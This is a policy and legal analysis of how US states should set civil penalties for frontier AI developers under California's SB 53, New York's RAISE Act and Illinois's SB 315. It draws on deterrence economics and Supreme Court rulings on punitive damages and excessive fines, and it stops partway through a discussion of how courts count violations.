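# Setting State Penalties for Frontier AI Developers When Other States May Add Their Own

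## The penalties that frontier AI developers face now

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Between September 2025 and July 2026, the governors of California, New York and Illinois each signed a law requiring these companies to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state. A company that violates these duties can face a civil penalty, which is money it must pay the government without a criminal conviction and apart from any compensation to victims. The European Union has its own fines for frontier AI developers.

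Frontier developers usually sell the same model in many places, so one safety lapse can break several laws. Any resulting harm can also occur in places that have no such law. A legislature setting a penalty for the lapse has to consider that other governments may penalize it too.

### Whom the laws cover, and for what

Three state laws use computing power to decide which AI developers they cover. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, general-purpose model whose training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or begun to. A "large" frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. The amended version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible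 AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, use the same two thresholds. The main civil penalties in all three laws apply only to large developers. Smaller frontier developers must still publish a short report on each new model and notify the state of serious incidents, but the penalty sections do not apply to them.

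The laws concern catastrophic risk, which they define narrowly as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or escaping the control of its developer or user.

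A large developer can incur a penalty in four ways. It can fail to publish or file a required document, above all its frontier AI framework, which publicly explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. It can fail to follow that framework. It can make a materially false or misleading statement about those risks or its compliance, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. Or it can fail to report a critical safety incident, such as a loss of control over a model that causes injury or death. The deadline for an ordinary report is 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. Illinois also penalizes large developers that don't hire an independent auditor each year.

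Causing a catastrophe is not itself a violation under these penalty sections. A developer whose model contributes to sixty deaths owes nothing under them if its documents were in order, its statements were honest, its report was on time and it followed its own framework. The developer writes that framework itself. SB 53 lists ten topics the framework must address, including risk thresholds, cybersecurity and outside testing, but sets no safety standard for any of them. A developer can therefore reduce its risk of a violation by committing to less, although it must publish those commitments.

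Only the state attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, can sue for these penalties.

### The amounts and the dates

California's SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million per violation and names only one factor for setting it, the severity of the violation. New York and Illinois have the same cap for a first violation but raise it to $3 million for each later one. California's law took effect on January 1, 2026, according to *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a comparison of the three statutes by the law firm Latham & Watkins. New York's penalty section, reproduced in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427*, takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois's law takes effect the same day, but its framework and audit duties do not begin until January 1, 2028. As of December 2026, California is the only one of the three states whose penalties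 are in force.

| Law | Maximum | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | $1 million per violation | January 1, 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | January 1, 2027 (framework and audit duties: January 1, 2028) |
| European Union, AI Act | 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | August 2, 2026 |

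New York and Illinois also have a small administrative penalty. A large developer must give a state agency a statement that identifies its owners and contacts, and must pay a share of the cost of administering the law. If it operates a frontier model in the state without a current statement, or leaves false information in one, the agency can charge it $1,000 a day, plus any unpaid share.

The European cap on fines rises with a company's turnover, while the American caps are fixed. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*. The percentage gives the higher cap once turnover passes €500 million, and at €20 billion the cap is €600 million. In the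 American case, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that only just qualifies as large. For a company forty times the size, it is 0.005%, or less than half an hour of sales.

### How the state figures shrank

In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill with penalties much closer to the European model, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The bill, SB 1047, was broader than SB 53 and came from the same state senator, Scott Wiener. It set maximum penalties of 10% of the cost of the computing power used for training for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to *California's SB 53*, an account of how that law developed by the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy group. If that computing power cost $1 billion, the maximums would have been $100 million and $300 million.

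New York's legislature passed the original RAISE Act in June 2025 with fixed caps of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for repeats. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), the bill covered models whose computing cost exceeded $100 million. SB 1047's percentages, 10% and 30%, give the same amounts for a model at exactly that threshold. New York's drafters may have arrived at their figures this way, or the match may be a coincidence. Fixed caps do not rise with a model's computing cost as SB 1047's penalties would have, so they weigh less on the largest companies.

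SB 53's penalties were also reduced over one summer. In early July 2025, the bill provided for a civil penalty but left the amount blank. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) then proposed three tiers, based on what the developer knew and how much danger it created. The lowest tier would cover unknowing violations that endangered nobody, such as a late report, and the developer would have 30 days to fix the violation before any penalty. The middle tier would cover knowing violations that created no danger and unknowing ones that did. The top tier would cover developers that knowingly created a danger of death, serious injury or catastrophe. By August, the maximum penalty ranged from $10,000 in the lowest tier to $10 million in the highest (California Assembly Committee on Appropriations, 2025). Amendments of September 5 cut the overall maximum to $1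 million. The final law also has no tiers, so the size of a penalty within that limit depends on the violation's "severity".

New York followed California when Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025. She signed it on the basis of amendments that replaced much of its text with California's and cut both of its penalty caps by 90 percent. Illinois then adopted New York's penalties unchanged. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes them as mirroring New York's structure.

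Legislators gave few reasons for these numbers. The clearest is in the *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53 (September 5, 2025)*, which lists the cut from $10 million to $1 million among changes made "to address opposition concerns". The same list includes removing mandatory audits and raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. The opponents were mostly business and technology associations. One of them, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, complained of New York's "significantly heavier penalties" in *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025), published while the RAISE Act awaited the governor's decision. In a transcript that CalMatters published, Wiener presented the $1 million figure as one of several simplifications. The cut therefore looks like a concession made to get the bill passed. The committee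 did not estimate what sum would deter a company with more than $500 million in revenue.

Other sponsors defended their laws as a whole rather than the penalty amounts. Andrew Gounardes, the RAISE Act's sponsor in the New York Senate, argued in June 2025 that the bill "ensures no one has an incentive to cut corners", according to eWeek's *AI Accountability Takes Center Stage as New York Approves RAISE Act*. The bill's caps were then ten times higher than they are now. In Illinois, Senator Mary Edly-Allen spoke of putting safeguards in place before a preventable catastrophe, according to the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*.

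None of these explanations mentions penalties that other states might add. The privacy committee's July analysis comes closest, listing New York's $10 million and $30 million beside the amount that California's bill still left blank. The committee used New York's figures only for comparison, and the top figure that went into SB 53 soon afterwards was $10 million, the same as New York's for a first violation. Five months later, New York lowered its penalties to California's new level. Legislators seem to have treated another state's figure as one to match, not as an amount to subtract from their own. Officials in California could easily have foreseen that other states would act, since Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for them when he signed it. Private negotiations may have covered matters that the published documents leave out.

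### A cap on each violation, but not on the total

How much a developer could owe depends on what counts as a "violation". SB 53 defines twelve terms, but not that one, and the New York and Illinois laws don't define it either.

Suppose a developer's framework promises a certain test before every release, but the company skips the test for four models in a row and states in each model's published report that it followed the framework. This could count as one violation, the decision to drop the test. It could also count as four, one for each model, or as eight, if each false statement counts separately from the skipped test. The maximum penalty in California would be $1 million, $4 million or $8 million. In New York it would be $1 million, $10 million or $22 million if "subsequent" covers later violations in the same lawsuit. If it covers only violations after a court has penalised the company,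 New York's $3 million cap for subsequent violations would not apply to any of these. The law's text does not settle which reading is right.

Delay raises the same difficulty. A framework published ninety days late might count as one violation or ninety. The statute expressly applies the $1,000 charge for a missing ownership statement per day but includes no daily count for the larger penalties, and a developer's lawyers would argue from that contrast that a late framework is a single violation. Courts will have to decide how to count violations, and until they do, nobody can determine a company's maximum exposure from the statute.

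The laws also do not refer to one another. New York's list of punishable failures covers only duties under its own act, so, as worded, an earlier penalty in California would not make a New York violation a "subsequent" one. All three laws state that their duties are cumulative with those under other law, and none of their penalty sections reduces what a company owes by what it has paid elsewhere. Each law lets a developer satisfy the state's incident-reporting rules by following an approved federal equivalent, but none has a comparable provision for overlapping state penalties.

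Yet the laws will overlap. Justine Gluck points out in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* that New York's law applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. Any model on sale across the country meets that test. Once the Illinois framework duty begins in 2028, a developer that breaks a promise it made in its framework in all three states could face action from all three attorneys general. The combined maximum penalty would be $3 million if the lapse counted as one first violation in each state, and $7 million if it counted as one later violation in each. Other states could add their own penalties, and the European Commission might also act.

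A legislator setting the penalty in a fourth state could conclude that the $3 million needs only a small addition. But none of the three attorneys general has to sue, so the legislator could instead choose a penalty that would be enough if none of them did. Should a state set its penalty as if it were acting alone, or as one of many states contributing to a total?

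## How large a penalty must be when one state acts alone

A state that can't count on other states to add penalties has to make its own large enough to deter a violation. Economists' standard method is to assume that a company weighs what it gains by breaking a rule against what it expects to pay, and then calculate the penalty that would make the violation unprofitable. That amount depends heavily on how often violators escape punishment.

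### The formula

The economist Gary Becker's essay *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968) treats breaking the law as an ordinary choice, which people make when it benefits them more than other uses of their time and money. Becker argues that fines should equal the harm offenders cause, and exceed it when conviction is uncertain.

Suppose a company gains G by breaking a rule and causes expected harm H to other people. If the state imposes a penalty F with probability p, the company's expected penalty is p × F. The company no longer profits from breaking the rule once p × F reaches G, so the gain-based penalty is G/p. If the state instead wants the company to bear the harm it causes, it sets p × F equal to H, and the harm-based penalty is H/p. The law and economics scholars A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell give this second result in a survey on the legal website FindLaw.

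Craswell (1999), in *Deterrence and Damages*, calls dividing by p the "multiplier principle" and finds early versions in work by Cesare Beccaria (1766) and Jeremy Bentham (1802). If the state punishes one violation in four, the penalty has to be four times what it would be if the state punished every violation.

The figures in this example are hypothetical. A frontier developer promises a safety measure in its published framework, such as a long series of tests before each major release. Skipping the measure saves the developer $200 million and causes $600 million of expected harm nationwide. The state has a 25% chance of discovering the lapse and winning a penalty. Dividing the savings and the harm by 0.25 gives a gain-based penalty of $800 million and a harm-based penalty of $2.4 billion.

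At $1 million per violation, the state would have to prove 800 violations to reach the lower figure. If a court counted the lapse as one violation, the expected penalty would be $250,000, about an eighth of 1% of what the developer saved. If it counted eight, as it might for four untested models with a false statement about each, the maximum would be $8 million, or 1% of the gain-based penalty. New York's higher cap for later violations would reduce the number needed to 268, if it applied within a single lawsuit.

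Better enforcement would lower the required penalty, but not to anything near $1 million.

| Chance of a penalty | Gain-based penalty | Harm-based penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $200 million | $600 million |
| 50% | $400 million | $1.2 billion |
| 25% | $800 million | $2.4 billion |
| 10% | $2 billion | $6 billion |

Even a state that caught every violation would need $200 million, because any smaller penalty would leave the developer with part of its saving.

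### Prices and sanctions

Whether the state should aim for $800 million or $2.4 billion depends on what it wants the developer to do. *Prices and Sanctions* (Cooter, 1984) distinguishes a price, which people pay for doing something the law permits, from a sanction, which they pay for doing something it forbids. Living Economics, a website that summarizes the article, illustrates the difference with parking and drunk driving. Drivers may decide that a convenient parking space is worth the ticket, and cities rarely charge repeat offenders more. But drivers aren't supposed to weigh the fine for drunk driving that way, and judges readily raise it for repeat offenders.

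A price should reflect the harm, so that people go ahead only when their gain is larger. A sanction is meant to stop the act altogether, and Cooter (1999), in *Punitive Damages, Social Norms, and Economic Analysis*, argues that it should slightly exceed the offender's gain. An offender who loses exactly what it gained has no reason either to obey or to disobey. The gain-based penalty in the example is therefore slightly more than $800 million. Huang (2016), in *The Equipoise Effect*, likewise questions the usual assumption that taking away the gain deters completely.

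Both penalties deter the developer in the example, because its $200 million saving is well below the $600 million harm. If the measure cost $700 million instead, the gain-based penalty would rise to $2.8 billion, and the developer would still carry out the measure. The harm-based penalty would stay at $2.4 billion, so the developer would expect to pay $600 million and would skip the measure. If the estimates were right, skipping it would also be better for society, because the measure would cost $100 million more than the harm it prevented.

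The duties in the state AI laws look more like prohibitions than permissions with a price. No payment should entitle a developer to publish false statements about catastrophic risk. New York and Illinois also raise their caps for repeat violations, as legislators tend to do with sanctions. There is a stronger case for making the developer bear the remaining risk as a cost of business when it trains and sells a powerful model, because the law permits that activity and the public benefits from it. For breaches of the statutes, a state therefore needs a penalty of at least the gain-based figure.

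The penalty need not be the maximum. Craswell points out that when a legal standard is clear and courts apply it without error, any penalty above the minimum needed to deter has the same effect, because companies can avoid it entirely by complying. In that case, a $2.4 billion penalty would deter companies from skipping tests no better than an $801 million one, but it would do no harm either. If courts sometimes punish companies that have complied, however, every increase gives companies more reason to be excessively cautious. The new AI laws are not yet that clear, because courts still have to decide what makes a statement "materially" misleading and when a developer has failed to follow a loosely worded framework.

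### Mistakes about gain and harm

A penalty set just above the gain can fail to deter if the court underestimates the gain even slightly. *Should Liability Be Based on the Harm to the Victim* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1993) gives the example of a person who gains $1,000 from a harmful act. If the court estimates the gain at $950 and charges that amount, the person still profits by $50 and commits the act, whether the harm is $2,000 or $200,000. If the court charged for the harm instead, the penalty would probably exceed $1,000 even with a large error.

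They also tested the point numerically, with a million people whose gains and harms each ranged from $1 to $100. When the court could be wrong by up to $1 about either amount, the total benefit to society fell by 32% under gain-based liability and by less than 1% under harm-based liability. When the court could be wrong by up to $25 about harm, but still only $1 about gain, the losses were 35% and 4%, respectively.

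The developer in the example is in the same position. If the state estimates the developer's saving at $190 million, the gain-based penalty is $760 million. The developer then expects to pay $190 million, so it still gains $10 million by skipping the tests, which causes the public an expected $600 million in harm. With a harm-based penalty, the state could underestimate the harm by almost two thirds and still deter the developer.

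This is a strong argument for basing penalties on harm where harm is roughly measurable. It is weaker for frontier AI, because an estimate of catastrophic harm could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more, while the cost of a set of tests should appear in the developer's budget. A cautious state could start from the developer's gain and add a generous margin. In the example, doubling the penalty to $1.6 billion would deter the developer even if the state had missed almost half of the developer's saving.

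### What else changes the figure

The formula treats p as known and fixed, but in practice it is neither. States can't estimate it from past cases because none has a record of penalizing frontier developers. Craswell adds that a developer's behavior depends on its own belief about p, so a state may need a larger penalty until companies have seen it enforce the law.

The chance of a penalty also varies with the offense, usually because serious violations are easier to notice and prove. Craswell shows that this can reduce the penalty a state needs. In his example, a company runs a 1% risk of a toxic leak that would do $6 million of damage, and it could alter its operations to limit the damage to $5 million. The alteration cuts expected harm by $10,000. If courts hold the company liable for only one leak in four, the alteration saves it $2,500 in expected damages, and damages must be multiplied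 by four to restore the full incentive. But if the milder leak also brings a lower chance of liability, 20% instead of 25%, the alteration saves the company $5,000, and a multiplier of two is enough. A state that fines flagrant violations more reliably than marginal ones may therefore need a penalty smaller than H/p.

A larger penalty also encourages concealment, which weakens deterrence. Becker noted that offenders with more at stake have reason to spend more on planning, lawyers and appeals. With an $800 million penalty, lowering the chance of paying from 25% to 20% is worth up to $40 million to the developer. If it succeeds, its expected penalty falls to $160 million and skipping the tests becomes profitable again. With a $1 million penalty, the same reduction is worth only $50,000.

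Silence is the most awkward form of concealment for the state AI laws. All three require developers to report critical safety incidents, but a report may lead investigators to the breach behind the incident. Suppose that reporting makes the $800 million penalty certain, while keeping quiet leaves a 25% chance of it. Reporting then costs the developer $600 million more in expectation, and an extra $1 million penalty for failing to report hardly changes that. A state could instead set a much lower penalty for breaches that developers report themselves. A certain penalty of $200 million has the same expected cost as a 25% chance of $800 million, so it would remove the reason for silence and still take away what the developer saved. None of the three laws sets out such a discount, although courts and attorneys general could take candor into account below the caps.

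A company that dislikes risk would fear a one-in-four chance of losing $800 million more than a certain loss of $200 million, so a smaller penalty would deter it. Risk aversion matters less for large companies than for individuals. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) treats firms as typically neutral toward risk.

A fine falls on the company, and so on its shareholders, but it may not affect the manager who skipped the tests. That manager may have earned a bonus for an early release and left before the case began. A larger fine helps only if the board responds by supervising its managers or cutting their pay. Companies' responses to real fines have not always matched the model.

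Developers do not capture all the benefits of their models. Suppose the tests delay a useful medical system by several months, which costs patients $500 million on top of the developer's $200 million. The tests then cost society $700 million to prevent $600 million of harm. A harm-based penalty would still make the developer run them, because the developer does not count the patients' loss. This overdeterrence is a reason to set penalties below H/p for conduct that brings wide benefits. The argument does not apply to false statements or late incident reports, since patients gain nothing from either.

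### Harm larger than the company

These adjustments change the amount a state should charge, but a company can't pay more than it has. Becker recognized that fines alone are not enough when the harm exceeds an offender's resources. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows that someone with $30,000 in assets treats a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000. An electric utility with $100 million might therefore build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses and spend too little on safety.

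Suppose skipping the tests raises the developer's chance of causing a $60 billion catastrophe from 1% to 2%, which adds $600 million in expected harm, as before. Suppose also that the developer has $15 billion in assets and that the law makes it pay for any catastrophe it causes, whether or not it was at fault. Its expected payment is $300 million without the tests and $150 million with them. Testing therefore saves it $150 million in liability but costs it $200 million, so it skips the tests even if courts always hold it liable. If it had enough assets to cover the full $60 billion, testing would save it $600 million in liability.

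Shavell found that the problem is less severe when the law makes companies pay only if they were careless, because taking proper care then removes the liability rather than just making it less likely. In the example, a developer that ran the tests would owe nothing if a catastrophe happened anyway. Testing would save it the whole $300 million it would otherwise expect to pay, which is more than the tests cost. This result depends on courts reliably holding careless developers liable. If they did so only a quarter of the time, a developer that skipped the tests would expect to pay $75 million, which is less than the tests cost, so it would skip them.

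Neither rule has much effect if the catastrophe is large enough. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, writes in Noema that once the damages would bankrupt a company, it has no financial reason to care how much worse the harm becomes. In the most extreme cases, there might be no functioning court left to collect the money.

### Charging for the catastrophe in smaller cases

Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes making developers pay before a catastrophe happens, through a form of punitive damages, which are sums a court awards on top of compensation. Victims of a smaller AI accident would sue the developer. If the same kind of failure could also have caused a catastrophe, the court would add an amount for the catastrophic risk the developer had taken. An article by Weil for the Institute for Law & AI calls these "near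 miss" cases.

Suppose that skipping the tests also creates a 10% chance of a limited accident, and that the victims always win their lawsuits. With punitive damages of $6 billion, the developer would expect to pay $600 million, which equals the expected harm from the catastrophe, and it could pay the award out of its $15 billion. But if the chance of a limited accident were less than 4%, the necessary award would exceed everything the company owns. If the chance were 10% but the victims won only one case in four, the necessary award would be $24 billion.

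Weil acknowledges the first difficulty, that liability has trouble with risks that are unlikely to produce warning shots. In the discussion of his post *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he also concedes that developers might work hard to prevent the small accidents that lead to punitive damages without doing much about the catastrophic risk. He therefore wants the formula to give heavy weight to how closely the two are linked, so that the largest awards follow accidents whose prevention would also make a catastrophe less likely. Courts would need expert evidence of that link and an estimate of the probability of an event that has never happened.

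According to Cooter, American juries set punitive damages with almost no guidance on the amount, and recent awards have ranged from 0.1 to 410,000 times the compensation. State laws usually reserve such damages for malicious, reckless or similarly bad conduct, so a developer that made an honest but harmful mistake might never face them.

Scholars also disagree about how much governments should rely on private lawsuits. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung regard tort law, the law of compensation for wrongful harm, mainly as a stopgap until proper regulation arrives. Weil (2024) rejects that view in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, arguing that liability deals directly with the harm developers impose on others. By February 2026, he was proposing a combination of punitive damages, liability regardless of fault, and insurance requirements that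 grow with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to a Harvard College (2026) notice for one of his talks.

### Requiring insurance

Shavell had already suggested compulsory insurance for companies that can't pay. An insurer that covers the developer for the full $60 billion would have to charge $600 million more if the developer skipped its tests. The developer would then run them, since they cost only $200 million. This works only if the insurer can tell whether it did. If the insurer can't, it charges the same premium either way and the developer has no reason to test. In Shavell's model, full compulsory cover under those conditions leads companies to take no care, which is worse than having no insurance. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, reaches the same conclusions about insurance and warns that minimum asset rules can keep companies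 with few assets out of worthwhile activities.

In a 2025 paper, Trout considers which of these outcomes is more likely for frontier AI by comparing the incentive problems that insurance could correct with the carelessness it could encourage. The problems he finds in the industry include a race for market share, overconfident founders, and safety research that rivals can use without paying for it. He concludes that insurance could help most with catastrophic risks, but that a useful market won't form without government action. He prefers a narrow mandate under which a specialized insurer, ideally owned by its policyholders, would cover a few major developers for catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. Developers could not meet the requirement by insuring themselves through a subsidiary.

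Trout works for a company in the AI insurance business, though he reports that it did not fund the paper. He also acknowledges that some insurers have underpriced risks to win customers, and that others have encouraged policyholders to treat requirements as a formality or hide information. Those failures are especially worrying here because insurers have no past AI catastrophes from which to calculate premiums.

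### Penalties before any harm

A penalty for the breach itself avoids much of this difficulty. The state can impose it as soon as it discovers the skipped tests, while the company is still solvent and nobody has been hurt. In the example, $800 million is enough, and a company with $15 billion can pay it. If the state had to wait for a catastrophe, which has a 2% chance of happening, and then had a one-in-four chance of success, the chance of a penalty would be only 0.5%. The gain-based penalty would then have to be $40 billion, far more than the company has. A court penalizing the breach also doesn't need to estimate the chance of a catastrophe, because the amount depends on what the tests would have cost.

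Shavell lists direct safety regulation among the remedies for companies that can't pay for the harm they cause. But he notes that regulators have to know which precautions to require, and that a company that meets the requirements still doesn't pay for the remaining risk. Smaller companies can also be unable to pay the early penalty. A developer that just qualifies as large under the state laws has annual revenue of a little over $500 million, so an $800 million penalty would exceed a year and a half of its sales.

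California, New York and Illinois are right to let their attorneys general seek penalties without waiting for an injury. But *Optimal Regulatory Enforcement* (Dari‐Mattiacci and Raskolnikov, 2024) identifies a limit on what larger penalties can achieve in regulated industries, where companies can leave an activity instead of complying with its rules. Where regulators also reward good compliance records, the highest possible penalty may not be the best one. A frontier developer can avoid a penalty more easily, because it can stay in business and promise less in the framework it writes for itself. For a penalty of this size to be effective, a state would also have to specify some of the tests itself.

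## How much one state may lawfully penalise

The $800 million and $2.4 billion penalties in the example cover a nationwide saving and a nationwide harm. A single state that tried to collect either sum would have to satisfy the US Constitution. Courts can strike down a penalty that is grossly excessive or that punishes a company for what it did in other states, as well as a state law that interferes too much with trade between states. These limits make it risky for a state to charge for harm to other states' residents, but they leave more room for a penalty that takes away a company's gain, especially in the state where the company made its decision.

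### Punishment for conduct in other states

The main rulings on this question come from private lawsuits over punitive damages. In 1990 Ira Gore, a doctor in Alabama, bought a new BMW for about $40,750 and later discovered that the company had repainted it before the sale. The repainting cost $601, and BMW's nationwide policy was not to disclose repairs costing less than 3% of a car's price. A jury put Gore's loss at $4,000 and added $4 million in punitive damages. Gore had argued for that sum by multiplying $4,000 by the roughly 1,000 repainted cars BMW had sold nationwide, only 14 of them in Alabama. Alabama's highest court cut the punitive award to $2 million because the jury had counted sales in other states.

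In *BMW of North America, Inc. v. Gore* (1996), five of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices found even the reduced award of $2 million unconstitutional. It was 500 times Gore's $4,000 loss, the harm was purely financial, and Alabama's own fine for such conduct was at most $2,000. The justices also wrote that a state's penalties must rest on its interest in "protecting its own consumers and its own economy". Alabama therefore could not punish BMW for sales that were lawful in the states where it made them, or use a penalty to change the company's policy in those states. Multiplying Gore's loss by the 14 cars sold in Alabama would have given $56,000, and Alabama's court eventually reduced the award to $50,000.

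The second case began when Curtis Campbell caused a car crash in Utah that killed one driver and disabled another. His insurer, State Farm, refused to settle the claims for his $50,000 policy limit. It assured Campbell and his wife that their assets were safe, then went to trial and lost, leaving Campbell with a judgment of $185,849. State Farm eventually paid, but the couple sued it for fraud and bad faith, and their lawyers presented evidence of 20 years of company practices in many states. The jury awarded $2.6 million in compensation and $145 million in punitive damages. The trial judge reduced these to $1 million and $25 million, but Utah's highest court restored the $145 million.

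In *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co. v. Campbell et al.* (2003), six justices of the U.S. Supreme Court rejected that award because Utah had used the case to punish State Farm's operations nationwide. *Gore* had left open whether a state could punish out-of-state conduct that was also unlawful where it occurred. The Court answered that, as a general rule, a state has no legitimate interest in using punitive damages to punish unlawful acts outside its borders. It added that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would satisfy due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair treatment by the law. Utah's court then reduced the award to about $9 million, nine times the compensation.

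The same ruling also weakens the argument that a penalty should be multiplied to make up for offenders who escape punishment. The Utah Supreme Court had relied on testimony that State Farm would be punished in at most one of every 50,000 cases, which on Becker's reasoning would justify a multiplier of at least 50,000. The U.S. Supreme Court said this had little to do with the harm the Campbells had suffered, though it accepted that a higher ratio of punitive to compensatory damages might be justified when an injury is hard to detect. The multiplier of four in the example would be much easier to defend than one of 50,000.

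A court could also treat frontier AI differently from car sales, because a developer sells the same model in every state. Gore had argued that a penalty based on Alabama sales alone would never make BMW change its national policy. The U.S. Supreme Court answered that nothing in the record showed BMW couldn't follow Alabama's rule in Alabama and keep its policy elsewhere. A developer can't limit safety tests to one state in that way, so a state could argue that protecting its own residents requires a penalty large enough to change the developer's national decision. *Gore* does not settle that argument. A developer would reply that skipping the tests is lawful in most states, and that one state may not use penalties to deter lawful conduct in the others.

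### Penalties that a legislature sets

These rulings apply only partly to civil penalties under a statute. In both, the justices were concerned in large part that a company could not have known how much a jury might make it pay. With a stated maximum in the statute, a company can know the most it could have to pay. The justices also compared each punitive award with the civil penalties the state's legislature had authorized for similar conduct. When the legislature has authorized the penalty itself, a court can compare it only with penalties in other statutes.

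Courts have long given legislatures more freedom over the size of penalties. In *St. Louis, Iron Mountain & Southern Railway v. Williams* (1919), a railway had overcharged two passengers in Arkansas by 66 cents each, and each recovered a $75 penalty under state law. The Supreme Court upheld the penalties, though each was about 114 times the loss. It held that a legislature may set a penalty according to the public wrong instead of the private loss, unless the result is wholly disproportionate and obviously unreasonable.

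The territorial limit applies more fully to fines set by legislatures. The U.S. Supreme Court wrote that penalties must protect a state's own consumers and economy, and it expressly included fines authorized by legislatures. The case did not involve such a fine, so the remark was not necessary to the decision and does not strictly bind later courts. But a legislature would be unwise to ignore it. Justifying a $2.4 billion penalty by adding up harm in all fifty states would invite the objection that the state was penalising harm outside its borders.

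### The Excessive Fines Clause

A penalty paid to the government must also satisfy the Eighth Amendment, which forbids excessive fines. The Supreme Court first struck down a fine on that ground in *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998). Bajakajian had tried to leave the country with $357,144 in cash without reporting it, as federal law required for amounts above $10,000. The money was lawful and he was taking it to repay a debt, but the government sought all of it. Five justices held that this would be "grossly disproportional" to the offense, which had deprived the government only of information and carried a maximum fine of $5,000 under the sentencing guidelines.

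In *Timbs v. Indiana* (2019), the Supreme Court held unanimously that the Eighth Amendment's Excessive Fines Clause applies to the states. Indiana had seized a Land Rover from Tyson Timbs, who had pleaded guilty to selling a small amount of heroin. The vehicle was worth about $42,000, more than four times the maximum fine of $10,000. The Court left Indiana's courts to decide whether the seizure violated the clause, and they later ruled that it did.

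Both cases involved individuals. In *Browning-Ferris Industries v. Kelco Disposal* (1989), the Supreme Court declined to decide whether the Excessive Fines Clause protects corporations, and it has not decided since. Colorado's highest court held in 2019 that it does, in a case about a motel company that owed $841,200 in daily fines for lacking workers' compensation insurance. The court also told judges to consider whether each day's fine is excessive, not whether the total is, which helps a state that reaches a large sum through many small violations. If the clause did not protect companies, they could still challenge an extreme penalty under due process.

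An $800 million penalty is more likely to pass this test than its size suggests. It would be four times what the developer saved and one and a third times the expected harm. By contrast, Bajakajian's offense had caused almost no loss. A court might still object that the harm was only a risk when the state sued, or that most of it would fall outside the state.

### Laws that change business elsewhere

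States have more freedom to impose rules with national effects than to punish on a national scale. *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) concerned a California law that bans the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers were kept in very small pens. Californians eat about 13% of the country's pork, and almost all of it comes from other states, so out-of-state farmers had to make most of the changes. Pork producers argued that the Constitution forbids almost any state law whose practical effect is to control business outside the state. All nine justices rejected that broad rule, and five upheld the dismissal of the case.

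By the same reasoning, a state could probably require safety tests for every frontier model sold there, even though one set of tests would then serve the whole country. It still may not favor its own businesses over other states' or directly regulate dealings that have no connection to it. Opponents can also try to show that a law's burden on interstate trade clearly exceeds its local benefits. *Ross* did not overrule *Gore*, which concerned the size of a punishment rather than the conditions for selling a product. A state may therefore be able to require the tests, but it is uncertain whether it can set a penalty large enough to make developers run them.

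The RAISE Act covers only models with some link to New York. Gluck points out that California's SB 53 has no such limit and that Governor Newsom presented it as going beyond the state's borders. Newsom's description of the law as a blueprint is weak evidence that the legislature meant to regulate companies with no link to California, because a blueprint is for other states to copy. California's courts also presume that a statute does not cover conduct outside the state unless the legislature clearly intended it to. If the attorney general sued a developer that neither worked nor sold in California, a judge would probably read a limit like New York's into the law.

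New York's limit determines which models the law covers but does not reduce the penalty for them. Once New Yorkers can use a model, the developer owes the state the same duties whether New York provides 1% or 50% of its customers. The two laws' shared definitions of catastrophic risk also do not specify where the fifty victims or the $1 billion in damage must be.

### How courts have counted violations

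Older consumer laws tie a penalty more closely to the state, because courts can count the people a company reached or the messages it sent there. California's largest case of this kind concerned surgical mesh implants sold by Ethicon, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson. A trial judge found that the company had misled doctors and patients for years about complications such as chronic pain. The state's unfair competition and false advertising laws each allow up to $2,500 per violation and, like SB 53, do not define a violation. The judge counted every misleading instruction leaflet and marketing communication, and treated each as a breach of both laws where the time limits for suing allowed. According to Justia's *California v. Johnson & Johnson*, the judge found 153,351 violations of one law and 121,844 of the other. At $1,250 each, the penalty was nearly $344 million.

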